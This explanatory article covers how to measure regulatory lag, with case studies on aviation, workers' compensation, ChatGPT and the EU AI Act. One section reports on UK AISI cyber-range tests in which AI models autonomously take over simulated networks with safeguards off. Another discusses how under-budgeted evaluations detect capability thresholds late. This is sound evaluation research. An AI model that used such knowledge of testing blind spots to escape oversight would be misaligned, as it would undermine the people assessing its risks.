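# Regulatory lag: measuring and forecasting the delay between new technology and government response

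## What is regulatory lag?

The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in December 1903. The United States Congress passed its first law on the safety of civil flying, the Air Commerce Act, in May 1926. Aviation industry leaders had asked for the law because they thought the public would not trust aeroplanes without federal safety standards. The delay of 22 years and five months between the flight and the law is a regulatory lag.

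Regulatory lag is the time from the appearance of a technological capability to a government response that addresses it. Measuring it requires choosing both dates. Most capabilities, unlike powered flight, have no agreed first day, and Congress may respond with an inquiry or a subsidy long before it passes a safety law. A figure for the lag is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which two events it uses.

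### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

People believed that law trails technology long before anyone regularly measured the delay. The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the idea systematically in 1922. He distinguished material culture (machines, houses, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. Material culture usually changes first, and until adaptive culture catches up, people live under arrangements that suited earlier conditions. Ogburn called this period of maladjustment a cultural lag.

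Ogburn wanted to measure such lags, and he worked through the case of workers' compensation in detail. American factories and railways were injuring large numbers of workers long before the states made employers compensate them. Until then, an injured worker had to sue for negligence, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or that the worker or a colleague had been careless. Five states had compensation acts in force at the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920, so Ogburn dated the end of the lag to about 1915.

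The start of the lag was harder for him to date because industry had grown gradually and nobody had counted the early accidents. He applied a recent death rate of about one per thousand a year to the 3.5 million men in industrial work at the 1870 census and got 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought was enough to justify a law. He settled on 1850–70 for the start and about half a century for the lag, though his dates allow anything from 45 to 65 years.

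Ogburn's claim can be measured, but his starting date depends on his judgment of when the country ought to have had a law. Someone who thought the negligence suit a fair remedy would have chosen a later date or denied that there was a lag at all. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that the theory presented judgments about what should have changed as statements about a sequence of events. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the hypothesis, attributes its long popularity to this mixture of judgment and description, which let social scientists take sides while still appearing to measure objectively.

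Regulatory lag is measured from when a capability first appears, so it doesn't require a judgment about when government ought to have responded. The drawback is that a long lag doesn't necessarily mean government failed, since there may have been very little to regulate for the first ten or twenty years.

In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why governments find it hard to act in time even when they want to. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that late control is difficult because people and institutions have arranged their affairs around the technology,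 and those who gain from it obstruct attempts to change it.

Collingridge's dilemma would hold whether the typical lag were two years or forty, so no measured lag can confirm or refute it. But he also tied two related quantities, control cost (the cost of correcting a mistaken decision) and response time, to the scale of the technology, which he judged by lead time, unit size, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. As Genus and Stirling recount, he applied these indicators to nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and argued that big, inflexible technologies make mistakes slow and expensive to correct. This suggests that once a harm is known, governments should take longer to deal with it where the technology is capital-intensive, which a researcher could check with dated cases. The first half of the dilemma is also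 a reason not to treat a lag of zero as the ideal, since a government that writes a rule on the first day doesn't yet know what effects the technology will have.

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. In the stronger version, the gap is also widening. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) assembled the case for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a volume that grew out of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. Peter French, whose ethics centre there paid for the project's first years, warned in the foreword that the lag "will grow exponentially" if society lets it increase.

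The two halves of Marchant's own chapter rest on different kinds of evidence. The half about technology cites many figures. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 sequences in 1982 to about 108 million in 2009, and the cost of sequencing fell 100,000-fold in roughly a decade.

The half about law consists mostly of cases. In 1990 Congress tied a schedule of clean-air requirements to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. The agency changed the standard in 1997, and the schedule stopped making sense. A 1958 clause banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at a high enough dose, but Congress did not revise the clause until 1996. Neither case is quite a regulatory lag in the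 sense used here, because the rule existed from the start and the science changed later. Marchant also quotes many experts who think the law is falling behind, but this is evidence of expert opinion rather than of the lag itself.

Taken literally, the claim that the gap is widening can be tested. A researcher would record when each new capability appeared and when government responded, for many technologies over a century, and check whether the delay grows. The volume has no such data. It compares growth rates with anecdotes, and transistor counts and statutes have no common unit, so the gap between them can't be calculated.

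"Growing" is also ambiguous, because a lag can be measured in years or in generations of technology. One of Marchant's examples is the Microsoft antitrust case, in which the appeals court remarked that it was judging conduct six years old. If computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, it doubles three or four times in six years. A lag could shrink from twenty years to six and still span more generations than before. A finding that recent lags are shorter in years would therefore not rule out a pacing problem measured in generations. A finding that computers improve exponentially does not establish that lags are growing by either measure.

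Collingridge's dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, although Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, treats them as more or less the same. The dilemma would arise even if technology advanced at a modest, constant speed, because it requires only that people learn of the harm after they have committed to the technology. The pacing problem requires technology to change faster than the law. Some lawyers doubt that this difference in speed matters. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that courts can adapt old, general law case by case and that the law should not try to keep up with technology.

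### Regulatory delay, and the lag of utility economics

Regulatory lag is the opposite of regulatory delay, which is the time a feasible technology waits for a permission that the law requires. The essayist Gwern Branwen drew this distinction in notes from 2013. A drug that works but cannot be sold until an agency approves it is in regulatory delay, while a chatbot that any company may release, and that the legislature addresses three years later, is a case of lag.

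The legal default determines which of the two delays arises. Developers wait for the government when the law forbids a technology until someone permits it, and the public waits when the law permits a technology until someone forbids it. Gwern observed that software, including AI, is mostly permitted by default, so it mostly faces regulatory lag. Faster approvals would shorten the wait for a drug but would not reduce the lag in regulating chatbots. A figure for "how slow regulators are" could measure either delay, so readers need to know which one.

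An older meaning of the term causes more trouble. Gwern found that almost all the research on regulatory lags concerned heavily regulated industries such as insurance and utilities. In utility economics, "regulatory lag" means the time between reviews of a monopoly's prices. A public commission reviews an electricity company's costs, sets its prices in a proceeding called a rate case, and leaves them in place until the next one. In the meantime, shareholders bear any increase in costs and the company keeps any savings it makes, so the lag gives a firm without competitors a reason to economise.

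There is still disagreement over whether to keep this kind of lag. Edison Electric Institute's *Alternative Regulation for Emerging Utility Challenges*, a survey by the American electricity companies' trade association, includes a table of "innovations to reduce regulatory lag". The survey was an exhibit in a Kentucky rate case in 2025. In a presentation to state consumer advocates, Wired Group (2025) argued against such innovations, saying that annual reconciliation of costs removes the incentive to cut spending between rate cases and that all these innovations move risk from shareholders to customers.

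Numbers from this literature do not carry over to new technology. For example, Gwern mentions a 1979 study of car insurance by Ippolito, in which the interval between price changes was 11 months in American states that left prices alone and 21 months in states that regulated them. These figures describe pricing procedure and involve no new technology.

### Three dates and three lags

A single subtraction hides where the time went. One government may take years to notice a capability and then write a rule in months, and another may do the reverse. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, deals with this by using three dates:

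- T0, the capability date, chosen for the appearance of the capability;
- T1, the recognition date, on which a public body first formally addresses it;
- T2, the binding-rule date, on which an enforceable rule covering it takes effect.

The recognition lag is T1 − T0, the response lag is T2 − T1, and the total lag is their sum, T2 − T0.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, for example, on 30 November 2022. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. The European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

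| | T0 | T1 | T2 | Recognition lag | Response lag | Total lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 30 Nov 2022 | 11 Apr 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 132 days | 126 days | 258 days |
| European Union | 30 Nov 2022 | 21 Apr 2021 | 2 Aug 2025 | −588 days | 1,564 days | 976 days |

The post also gives a total of 258 days for China, but it puts the draft roughly 170 days after the release, when the draft's publication date makes it 132. This doesn't change the total, because an error in T1 only moves time from one component to the other. It would matter a good deal to someone who wanted to know whether Chinese officials took longer to notice the technology or to write the rules.

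The European row has a negative recognition lag because a policy document came before the capability. Ogburn allowed for this in 1922, but thought it would take an unusual degree of planning and prediction. The negative figure somewhat overstates the Commission's foresight, since its 2021 proposal contained nothing on general-purpose AI and legislators drafted that chapter only after ChatGPT had become popular. A stricter reading would place T1 after ChatGPT's release, which would make the recognition lag positive but leave the total at 976 days, about 32 months.

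Many cases have no T2. When a study ends before the binding rule arrives, the researcher knows only the lag's minimum length, and statisticians call the case right-censored. Leaving these cases out would make governments look faster than they are.

### Who needs the figure, and how much of it exists

Legislators already guess at regulatory lag when they put an expiry or review date in a statute, because they have to estimate how long its terms will fit the technology and how soon anyone would otherwise revisit them. California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle mandate came with a review every two years. In 2002 the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on therapeutic cloning rather than a permanent ban, partly because the expiry would force the question to be reconsidered. A record of past lags would give legislators some evidence for choosing these intervals.

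Recognition time and response time are more useful to a regulator separately than as a total. A regulator might hire people who follow the research if recognition takes up most of the lag, or examine its rule-making procedure if the response does. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* finds that most of the lag for AI is in the response, with governments acknowledging a capability fairly quickly but taking a long time to impose binding rules, although this finding is based on few cases.

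Forecasters want to know how many versions of a technology will be released and replaced between one round of rules and the next. Gwern concluded from governments' slow responses in the past that a transition to far more powerful AI could run for five years or more without meaningful political control.

Measurements of regulatory lag have many uses, but few exist. The LessWrong post reports no formal method for quantifying the lag and very few estimates. Its data cover six AI milestones in four jurisdictions, which gives at most 24 cases, several of them right-censored. Gwern's estimates are informal and cover a handful of technologies.

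The large databases count laws and other documents on AI governance. Stanford University's AI Index tracks legislation in 75 countries and lists 25 American federal regulations on AI in 2023 and 59 in 2024. AGORA, a catalogue at Georgetown University, lists more than 950 documents on AI governance. These counts show that governments are doing more than they used to, but not how long they took to act, because a tally of rules per year doesn't include T0.

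## When does a capability begin to exist?

The lag for civil aviation is 22 years and five months if the count starts from the Wright brothers' first flight. It is less than 18 years if the count starts in September 1908, when Thomas Selfridge became the first person to die in an aeroplane crash, and a little over 12 if it starts in January 1914, when the first scheduled passenger airline opened in Florida. A researcher can therefore nearly halve the lag for the same law by choosing a different T0.

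There are at least seven kinds of start date to choose from.

| Start date | Evidence that fixes it | Question it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First laboratory demonstration | Test logs, laboratory notebooks, witnesses | How early could a fully informed government have acted? |
| Publication | A dated paper, patent or announcement | How long did officials take once they could have read about it? |
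| Public release | A launch date or first sale | How long could people use it before a rule covered it? |
| Affordable access | Price records and a chosen price | How long could ordinary buyers, or small criminal groups, obtain it without a rule? |
| A set level of adoption | Sales or user counts and a chosen share | How long did government wait once many people were exposed? |
| First credible warning | A dated report or letter from someone with relevant knowledge | How long did government take to act on expert advice? |
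| First documented harm | An accident report, medical record or court file | How long did people go unprotected after the danger was plain? |

Events don't always happen in this order. Experts may warn about a technology before anyone has built it, and it may hurt someone before its developer publishes anything. The dates can also be far apart. For example, armed forces flew drones decades before hobbyists could buy them.

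Dating a capability from a laboratory demonstration usually gives a long lag, but for much of that time nobody outside the laboratory may have been able to know about it. Dating it from publication avoids this problem. Dating it from affordable access or adoption requires the researcher to choose a numerical threshold, and a stricter threshold gives a later T0 and a shorter lag.

Of the possible starting dates, the date of a warning is the easiest to choose unfairly. People issue many warnings that come to nothing, so a historian who already knows about the harm can usually find an early warning of it, as historians of asbestos have. A fairer test of a warning's credibility would use only what officials could have known at the time. Dates of harm have a different weakness, because a victim or doctor may report an injury years after it happened.

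### What faster adoption changes

Economists who study diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users, have far more data than anyone who studies regulatory lag. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), estimated adoption lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Countries rarely record the arrival date, so the economists inferred it from the curve of later use, which bends most sharply soon after a technology arrives.

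The average lag was 41 years, ranging from 117 for textile spindles to two for 4G phone networks. According to the paper's abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, in which the only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G, average seven and two years. The decline is slower in rich countries, where the lag shrinks by about 0.7% for each year later that a technology was invented, a rate at which it takes a century to halve.

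These estimates are rough. Only 57% of the country-technology pairs gave a plausible and precise result. The method also cannot place an arrival later than the first year of a country's data, because it takes the logarithm of the time since arrival. For tractors, the median, 90th and 99th percentiles are all 69 years, which seems to reflect when the statistics begin more than when tractors arrived.

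Fink and colleagues' invention dates correspond to different start dates in the table for different technologies. 3G is dated from its public launch in Japan in 2001, but electric cars are dated from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Drivers were already buying electric cars around 1900, and counting from then would roughly triple the estimated lag of 37 years.

A second dataset, Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH), covers the next stage, in which people take up a technology that has already reached their country. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) started with 5,990 national series on 130 technologies and kept the 1,750 that an S-shaped logistic curve fit well. Growth from 10% to 90% of the final level takes ln 81 / *k* years, or about 4.4 / *k*, where *k* is the steepness of the curve. The median *k* rose from 0.10 for the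 oldest technology, which went on sale in 1743, to 0.61 for the newest, from 2011, so the time this growth takes fell from 44 years to 7.2.

The trend is weak evidence about any single technology. No combination of characteristics that Greene and colleagues tried, including the date of first sale, explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. HATCH also leaves out inventions that never reached the market, and its older entries may be the more complex ones.

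When people adopt a technology faster, it reaches a set share of users sooner. It probably becomes affordable sooner too, since prices tend to fall as production grows. The first documented harm should also come sooner, because a fault that injures one user in a million each year will probably show up within months among ten million users but may stay hidden for decades among ten thousand. Faster adoption doesn't change the dates of the laboratory demonstration, the publication or the release.

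Suppose engineers demonstrate a technology in year 0 and a binding rule takes effect in year 25. If ownership reaches a tenth of households in year 20, the lag measured from adoption is five years. If it reaches a tenth in year 8, the lag is 17 years, even though the rule takes effect at the same time. Measured from the demonstration, the lag is 25 years in both cases. A historian who measures only from adoption could therefore conclude that governments are responding more slowly when the only change is that households are adopting technology sooner.

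For chatbots, release and adoption now happen at almost the same time. By mid-2023, about seven months after its release, ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users, which Fink and colleagues compare to an eighth of the world's workforce.

### Why AI capabilities are harder to date

Developers have an AI model for weeks or months before outsiders do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra, an unreleased model, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks to strengthen its protections. The company demonstrated the capability internally, so outsiders can say only that it did so no later than 1 September.

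Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) on its standard set of short hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. On longer exercises AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that performance would still improve beyond that. A success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more effort, so weak testing makes T0 too late.

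Capabilities mostly improve by degrees, so the date one begins to exist depends on the threshold chosen. One of AISI's measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models have since exceeded both trends. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a threshold *n* times as high is reached *d* × log₂ *n* months later. Neither one-hour nor eight-hour tasks are obviously the right threshold, but raising it from one hour to eight adds three doublings, which makes T0 14 months later at the faster rate and 24 months later at the slower.

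Finally, a model may be able to do things that its users can't get it to do, because developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round these protections, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to give its advanced security functions to a small group of testers first. The model's release date is therefore a poor guide to when the capability became available. If the concern is thieves who copy the model and remove its protections, the relevant date is when it first succeeded without them. For misuse by ordinary customers, it is when the public version could do the same thing, or when people learned to defeat its safeguards reliably.

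### Dating one capability: attacks on simulated networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16, so a threshold of half the steps would give an earlier T0 than a threshold of all 32.

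OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and Digital Today dates AISI's report on it to 30 April. A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates AISI's report on those results to 13 May. A researcher who requires success in most attempts would date the capability to May rather than April, but with only ten attempts per model, the difference could easily be chance.

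AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company with much stronger security, and its builders planted no weak route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 in model usage, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If "affordable" means under $200 a run, only GPT-6.2 Astra qualifies.

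AISI had switched off the safeguards for these tests, so the results do not show when the public could do the same. A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models started as though they already had a foothold in the network, but without login credentials. The Last Ones also starts from inside the network, so the two ranges can still be compared, but the error makes the December result weak evidence about breaking into a hardened network from outside.

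These events give at least seven defensible capability dates, all in 2026.

| Date | Event | What it dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | The first announced model to take over the small network in AISI's tests |
| 30 April | AISI reports on GPT-5.5 | A second company's model doing the same |
| 13 May | AISI reports 6 successes in 10 | Success on the small network in most attempts |
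| 1 September | OpenAI gives Astra its highest risk rating for hacking | The developer's own finding about well-protected systems |
| 3 September | OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra | The public launch, with safeguards, of a model that solved Zero Energy without them |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra | Independent success on the hardened network |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the results | Public, independent evidence of that success |

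The 3 September date comes from Mathrubhumi. The seven dates span 238 days, and about half of that spread comes from the choice of threshold. The three dates for the small network fall within 36 days of each other and the four for hardened targets within 91 days, with a gap of 111 days between the two groups. China's total lag for generative AI was 258 days, so for a fast government the uncertainty in T0 can be almost as large as the lag.

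This evidence does not yet give a date for stricter thresholds. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff monitoring for intruders and responding to them, so the test cannot show when a model could first have evaded such a team. The next version will have separate tests for attackers who start outside the network and those who already have a foothold. T0 for the hardened network could also be as early as July. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

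Because AISI is part of the British government, one of its reports could be used to date both the capability and the government's recognition of it. The recognition lag would then be zero by construction. Taking T0 from the developer's announcement avoids this.

### How testers can miss a threshold

Even with a fixed threshold, testers may be late to notice that a model has crossed it, because hard tests cost more. Bova (2025) simulated this delay in a short conference paper, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*. When the tester is a public body, the delay is part of the recognition lag.

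The simulation follows AI systems at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. The length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months, a trend Bova took from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Because the simulation sets each system's true ability, the true crossing date is known, which it never is for real models.

Bova's "gold standard" is a full test, with tasks ranging from those the system would pass 90% of the time to those it would pass only 10% of the time. A task that is twice as long costs about twice as much to run. Bova cut the budget to various fractions of the full cost and assumed that testers would drop the hardest tasks first. In a test with a wide range of task lengths, roughly half the money is spent on tasks more than half as long as the longest one, so a tester with half the budget loses approximately those tasks.

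Bova compared two estimators, or ways of turning results into a verdict:

- The logistic estimator fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success at each task length and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%. It signals a crossing at 2²⁰ seconds, about 12 days.
- The weighted score adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight, which imitates the common practice of setting a pass mark on a benchmark. The pass mark is 62.5, roughly what a system at the 12-day threshold would score.

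Bova ran the simulation repeatedly for each budget and calculated how often each estimator signalled a crossing at each date. The detection lag is the median extra time before detection, counting only runs with a detection.

The logistic estimator worked well even on heavily reduced budgets, with detections rising steeply around the true threshold. The weighted score worked only with close to the full budget. On smaller budgets it signalled late or, in a growing share of runs, not at all. Without the hardest tasks, a system could pass nearly every task in the test and still fall short of the pass mark.

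The measure probably understates the problem because it leaves out the runs with no detection, which are right-censored and are the worst failures. The comparison also favours the logistic estimator, since the simulated systems succeed and fail according to a logistic curve with a fixed slope. Bova found that the slopes for real models vary considerably, and AISI notes that AI fails at some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard.

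The logistic estimator also can locate the 50% point only if the model fails some tasks. AISI's set of short hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

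## When has a government responded?

Governments usually respond to a technology in stages. A minister may comment on it within days, an agency may publish advice the next year, and a legislature may pass a law whose duties apply two years after the vote. A researcher could measure the lag to any of these points.

| End date | What has changed by then | Why it may mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official statement | Officials have shown that they know about the capability | Nobody has to do anything differently |
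| Guidance | Companies know what an agency wants | They can usually ignore it |
| Bill or draft rule | There is a text to argue about | It may change or fail |
| Enactment | Legislators have settled the text | Its duties may not apply for years |
| Entry into force | The text is law | Some duties may still have a later start date |
| First enforcement | An authority has made someone comply or pay | A rule that everyone obeys never reaches this point |
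| Measured reduction in harm | Fewer people suffer the harm | Something other than the rule may be the cause |

The binding-rule date, T2, is the day a rule's duties start to apply. In many laws this is also the day of entry into force, but European Union laws often enter into force a year or more before their duties apply. Most people want regulation to reduce harm, but dating that reduction requires some reason to think the rule caused it and a count of the harm from before the rule, which doesn't exist for most AI capabilities.

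These events can also happen out of order. An agency with suitable powers can enforce an existing law against a new product before anyone has drafted a new law.

### Liu's test

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, counts a government response as "substantive" if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded scheme to help people adjust, or delivers material support. Under this test, public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag by themselves. The article is about embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and movement, but the test would work for other technologies.

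Liu also divides the lag into three parts, each with its own start and end:

- The observational lag is the time until the use of the technology, and its effects on the tasks people do, become reliably visible.
- The institutional lag runs from the moment someone verifies a signal of this kind to the first substantive response.
- The distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the workers or regions affected.

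In a warehouse, for example, robots may take over moving goods while workers continue to pick and pack them. Employment statistics show no change, because everyone still has a job. Robot counts don't help much either, because they don't show which tasks the robots took over. In 2024, for instance, the world's factories had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, but that figure doesn't distinguish between tasks. The observational lag could therefore last for years, even in an industry on which governments already collect careful data.

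The recognition lag can end long before the observational lag, because officials can address a technology before they have any data on it. China ended its recognition lag for humanoid robots and embodied AI by 2026, when it published a national system of standards for them. Liu points out that the system does not set up regular reporting on where firms use the robots or what happens to the workers, so the observational lag continues.

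Under Liu's test, opening a review ends the lag, even if the agency closes the review a year later and does nothing. The institutional lag starts only once the government has verified a problem, so a government that takes five years to verify one and a month to act has an institutional lag of one month. That figure makes sense only alongside the observational lag. Liu suggests recording coverage as well, because a government may respond quickly to the robots it knows about while most go unreported. The article measures none of the three lags.

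### ChatGPT: four months or five years

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a convenient T0 because nobody disputes the date. The table lists what three governments and the European Union did afterwards.

| Date | Event | Days after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's data-protection authority restricts ChatGPT | 120 |
| 11 April 2023 | China publishes draft rules for generative AI | 132 |
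| 15 August 2023 | China's rules take effect | 258 |
| 30 October 2023 | The US president signs an executive order on AI | 334 |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act | 373 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | 610 |
| 2 August 2025 | Its duties for general-purpose models apply | 976 |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems already on the market must mark AI-generated output | 1,463 |
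| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the main group of high-risk uses are due to apply | 1,828 |

The Italian authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and opened an inquiry. Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023) dates the announcement to 30 March. *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (D'Emilio and O'Brien, 2023) dates it to 31 March, which would make the lag 121 days.

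The later dates come mostly from the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which applies in stages. Its marking duty requires a machine-readable label on synthetic text, images, audio and video. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

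The lag is four months if measured to the Italian order and five years if measured to the AI Act's high-risk duties. Both figures are correct for the same product and even the same user, because someone who uses ChatGPT in Rome falls under both the Italian authority and the AI Act.

Liu's test rules out some of the dates but not the earliest or latest, so the range stays the same. The Italian order passes because it changed what OpenAI was allowed to do and opened a formal inquiry. China's draft fails because it was a consultation, and the EU's political agreement fails because it created no new obligations.

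The figures measure different kinds of response. An authority took 120 days to use a law it already had. China took 258 days to write a new rule and put it into effect, and the EU took 976 days to do the same for general-purpose models. The 1,828-day figure is relevant to someone worried about a particular use, such as an employer screening job applicants with a chatbot. It is a poor measure of the response to ChatGPT itself, because writing emails and answering questions are not high-risk uses under the act.

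### Which of these were responses to ChatGPT?

Italy acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. Because the GDPR is enforceable and covered ChatGPT, its start date could serve as T2, which would make the total lag −1,650 days. That figure correctly reflects that OpenAI had legal duties towards its European users from ChatGPT's first day, but it seems wrong as a description of how Europe handled chatbots.

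The GDPR covered only part of what was new. The authority's complaints included OpenAI's failure to tell people how it used their data, and D'Emilio and O'Brien report that the order followed a data breach. An authority could have made similar complaints about a shopping website, so the order responded to the product but hardly to the capability of writing fluent text on any subject.

China's rules on synthetic media are a similar case. They took effect on 10 January 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's release, and covered programs that answer questions in text. Officials had finished writing them before the release, so the 41 days do not measure a response to ChatGPT.

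The AI Act is harder to classify because legislators kept rewriting it. The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models, but it required providers to tell people when they were talking to a machine, which would have applied to ChatGPT. The member states' governments added provisions on general-purpose systems during 2022 and adopted their joint position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, so they must have started drafting it before the release. Only the dedicated chapter on these models came afterward.

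The duties that took effect in August 2025 are partly a response to ChatGPT, but the high-risk duties mostly are not, since the Commission had proposed them in 2021. To confidently attribute a rule to a capability, a researcher would have to know whether legislators would have written it anyway. Successive drafts give some evidence because they show which provisions appeared after T0, but they can't show whether those provisions were already planned.

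A negative lag can arise in at least three ways. Officials may have foreseen the capability. They may instead have written a law, such as the GDPR, so broad that it covers things they never thought of. Or the researcher may have matched the capability with a document that barely addresses it. Only the first is evidence of foresight, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which of the three occurred.

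Moving T0 can also change the sign of the lag. The EU's recognition lag is −588 days if the capability dates from ChatGPT. But GPT-3, an earlier model, could also write fluent text, and OpenAI opened it to selected customers in June 2020. If the capability dates from then, the Commission's proposal came about ten months after it. Negative lags also distort averages. China acted four months late, but averaging its 132 days with the EU's −588 gives −228, as if the two governments typically acted seven months early.

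It helps to give two end dates, one for an older rule that already applied and one for the first rule that legislators wrote or amended with the capability in view. For ChatGPT in the EU, these dates give lags of −1,650 days and 976 days. The first shows that users had some protection all along, and the second is closer to what people usually mean by a response.

### Rules that move or disappear

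Until July 2026, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026, 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

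According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), the change appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. A researcher who had entered the old date in a dataset that spring would have understated the lag by 487 days. The 1,828-day figure is also a forecast because it relies on a scheduled date, and the case remains right-censored until the duties actually apply.

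The new deadline will not cover every high-risk system. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as it doesn't change the design, so the lag for those systems may never end.

The same regulation also added bans on AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The bans also cover other systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. They applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation entered into force. A single lag figure for the AI Act would combine a rule that legislators delayed by 16 months with one that they wrote and applied within the same year.

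A government can also withdraw a response. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, after 448 days. The American lag is 334 days if the first response ends it, but it is right-censored at more than four years if the rule must still be in force when the researcher measures it.

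Neither treatment is obviously right. The 334-day lag correctly shows how soon the US government acted, but a reader may assume that the rule still exists. Reporting how long the rule was in force alongside the lag would avoid this. Italy's restriction would also need both figures, because it was temporary from the start. DataGuidance (2023) reports that on 12 April, 13 days after the order, the authority offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met a list of requirements by the end of April.

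### Does soft law count?

Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and commitments that set expectations without legal force. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant compiled a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI. About 90% of them date from 2017 to 2019, years before ChatGPT. Many such programmes set out principles for AI in general, so counting them as responses would give a negative lag for nearly every AI capability developed since.

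Government institutions created only 36% of the programmes, or about 230. A company's own code of conduct is not a government response. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mention any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them.

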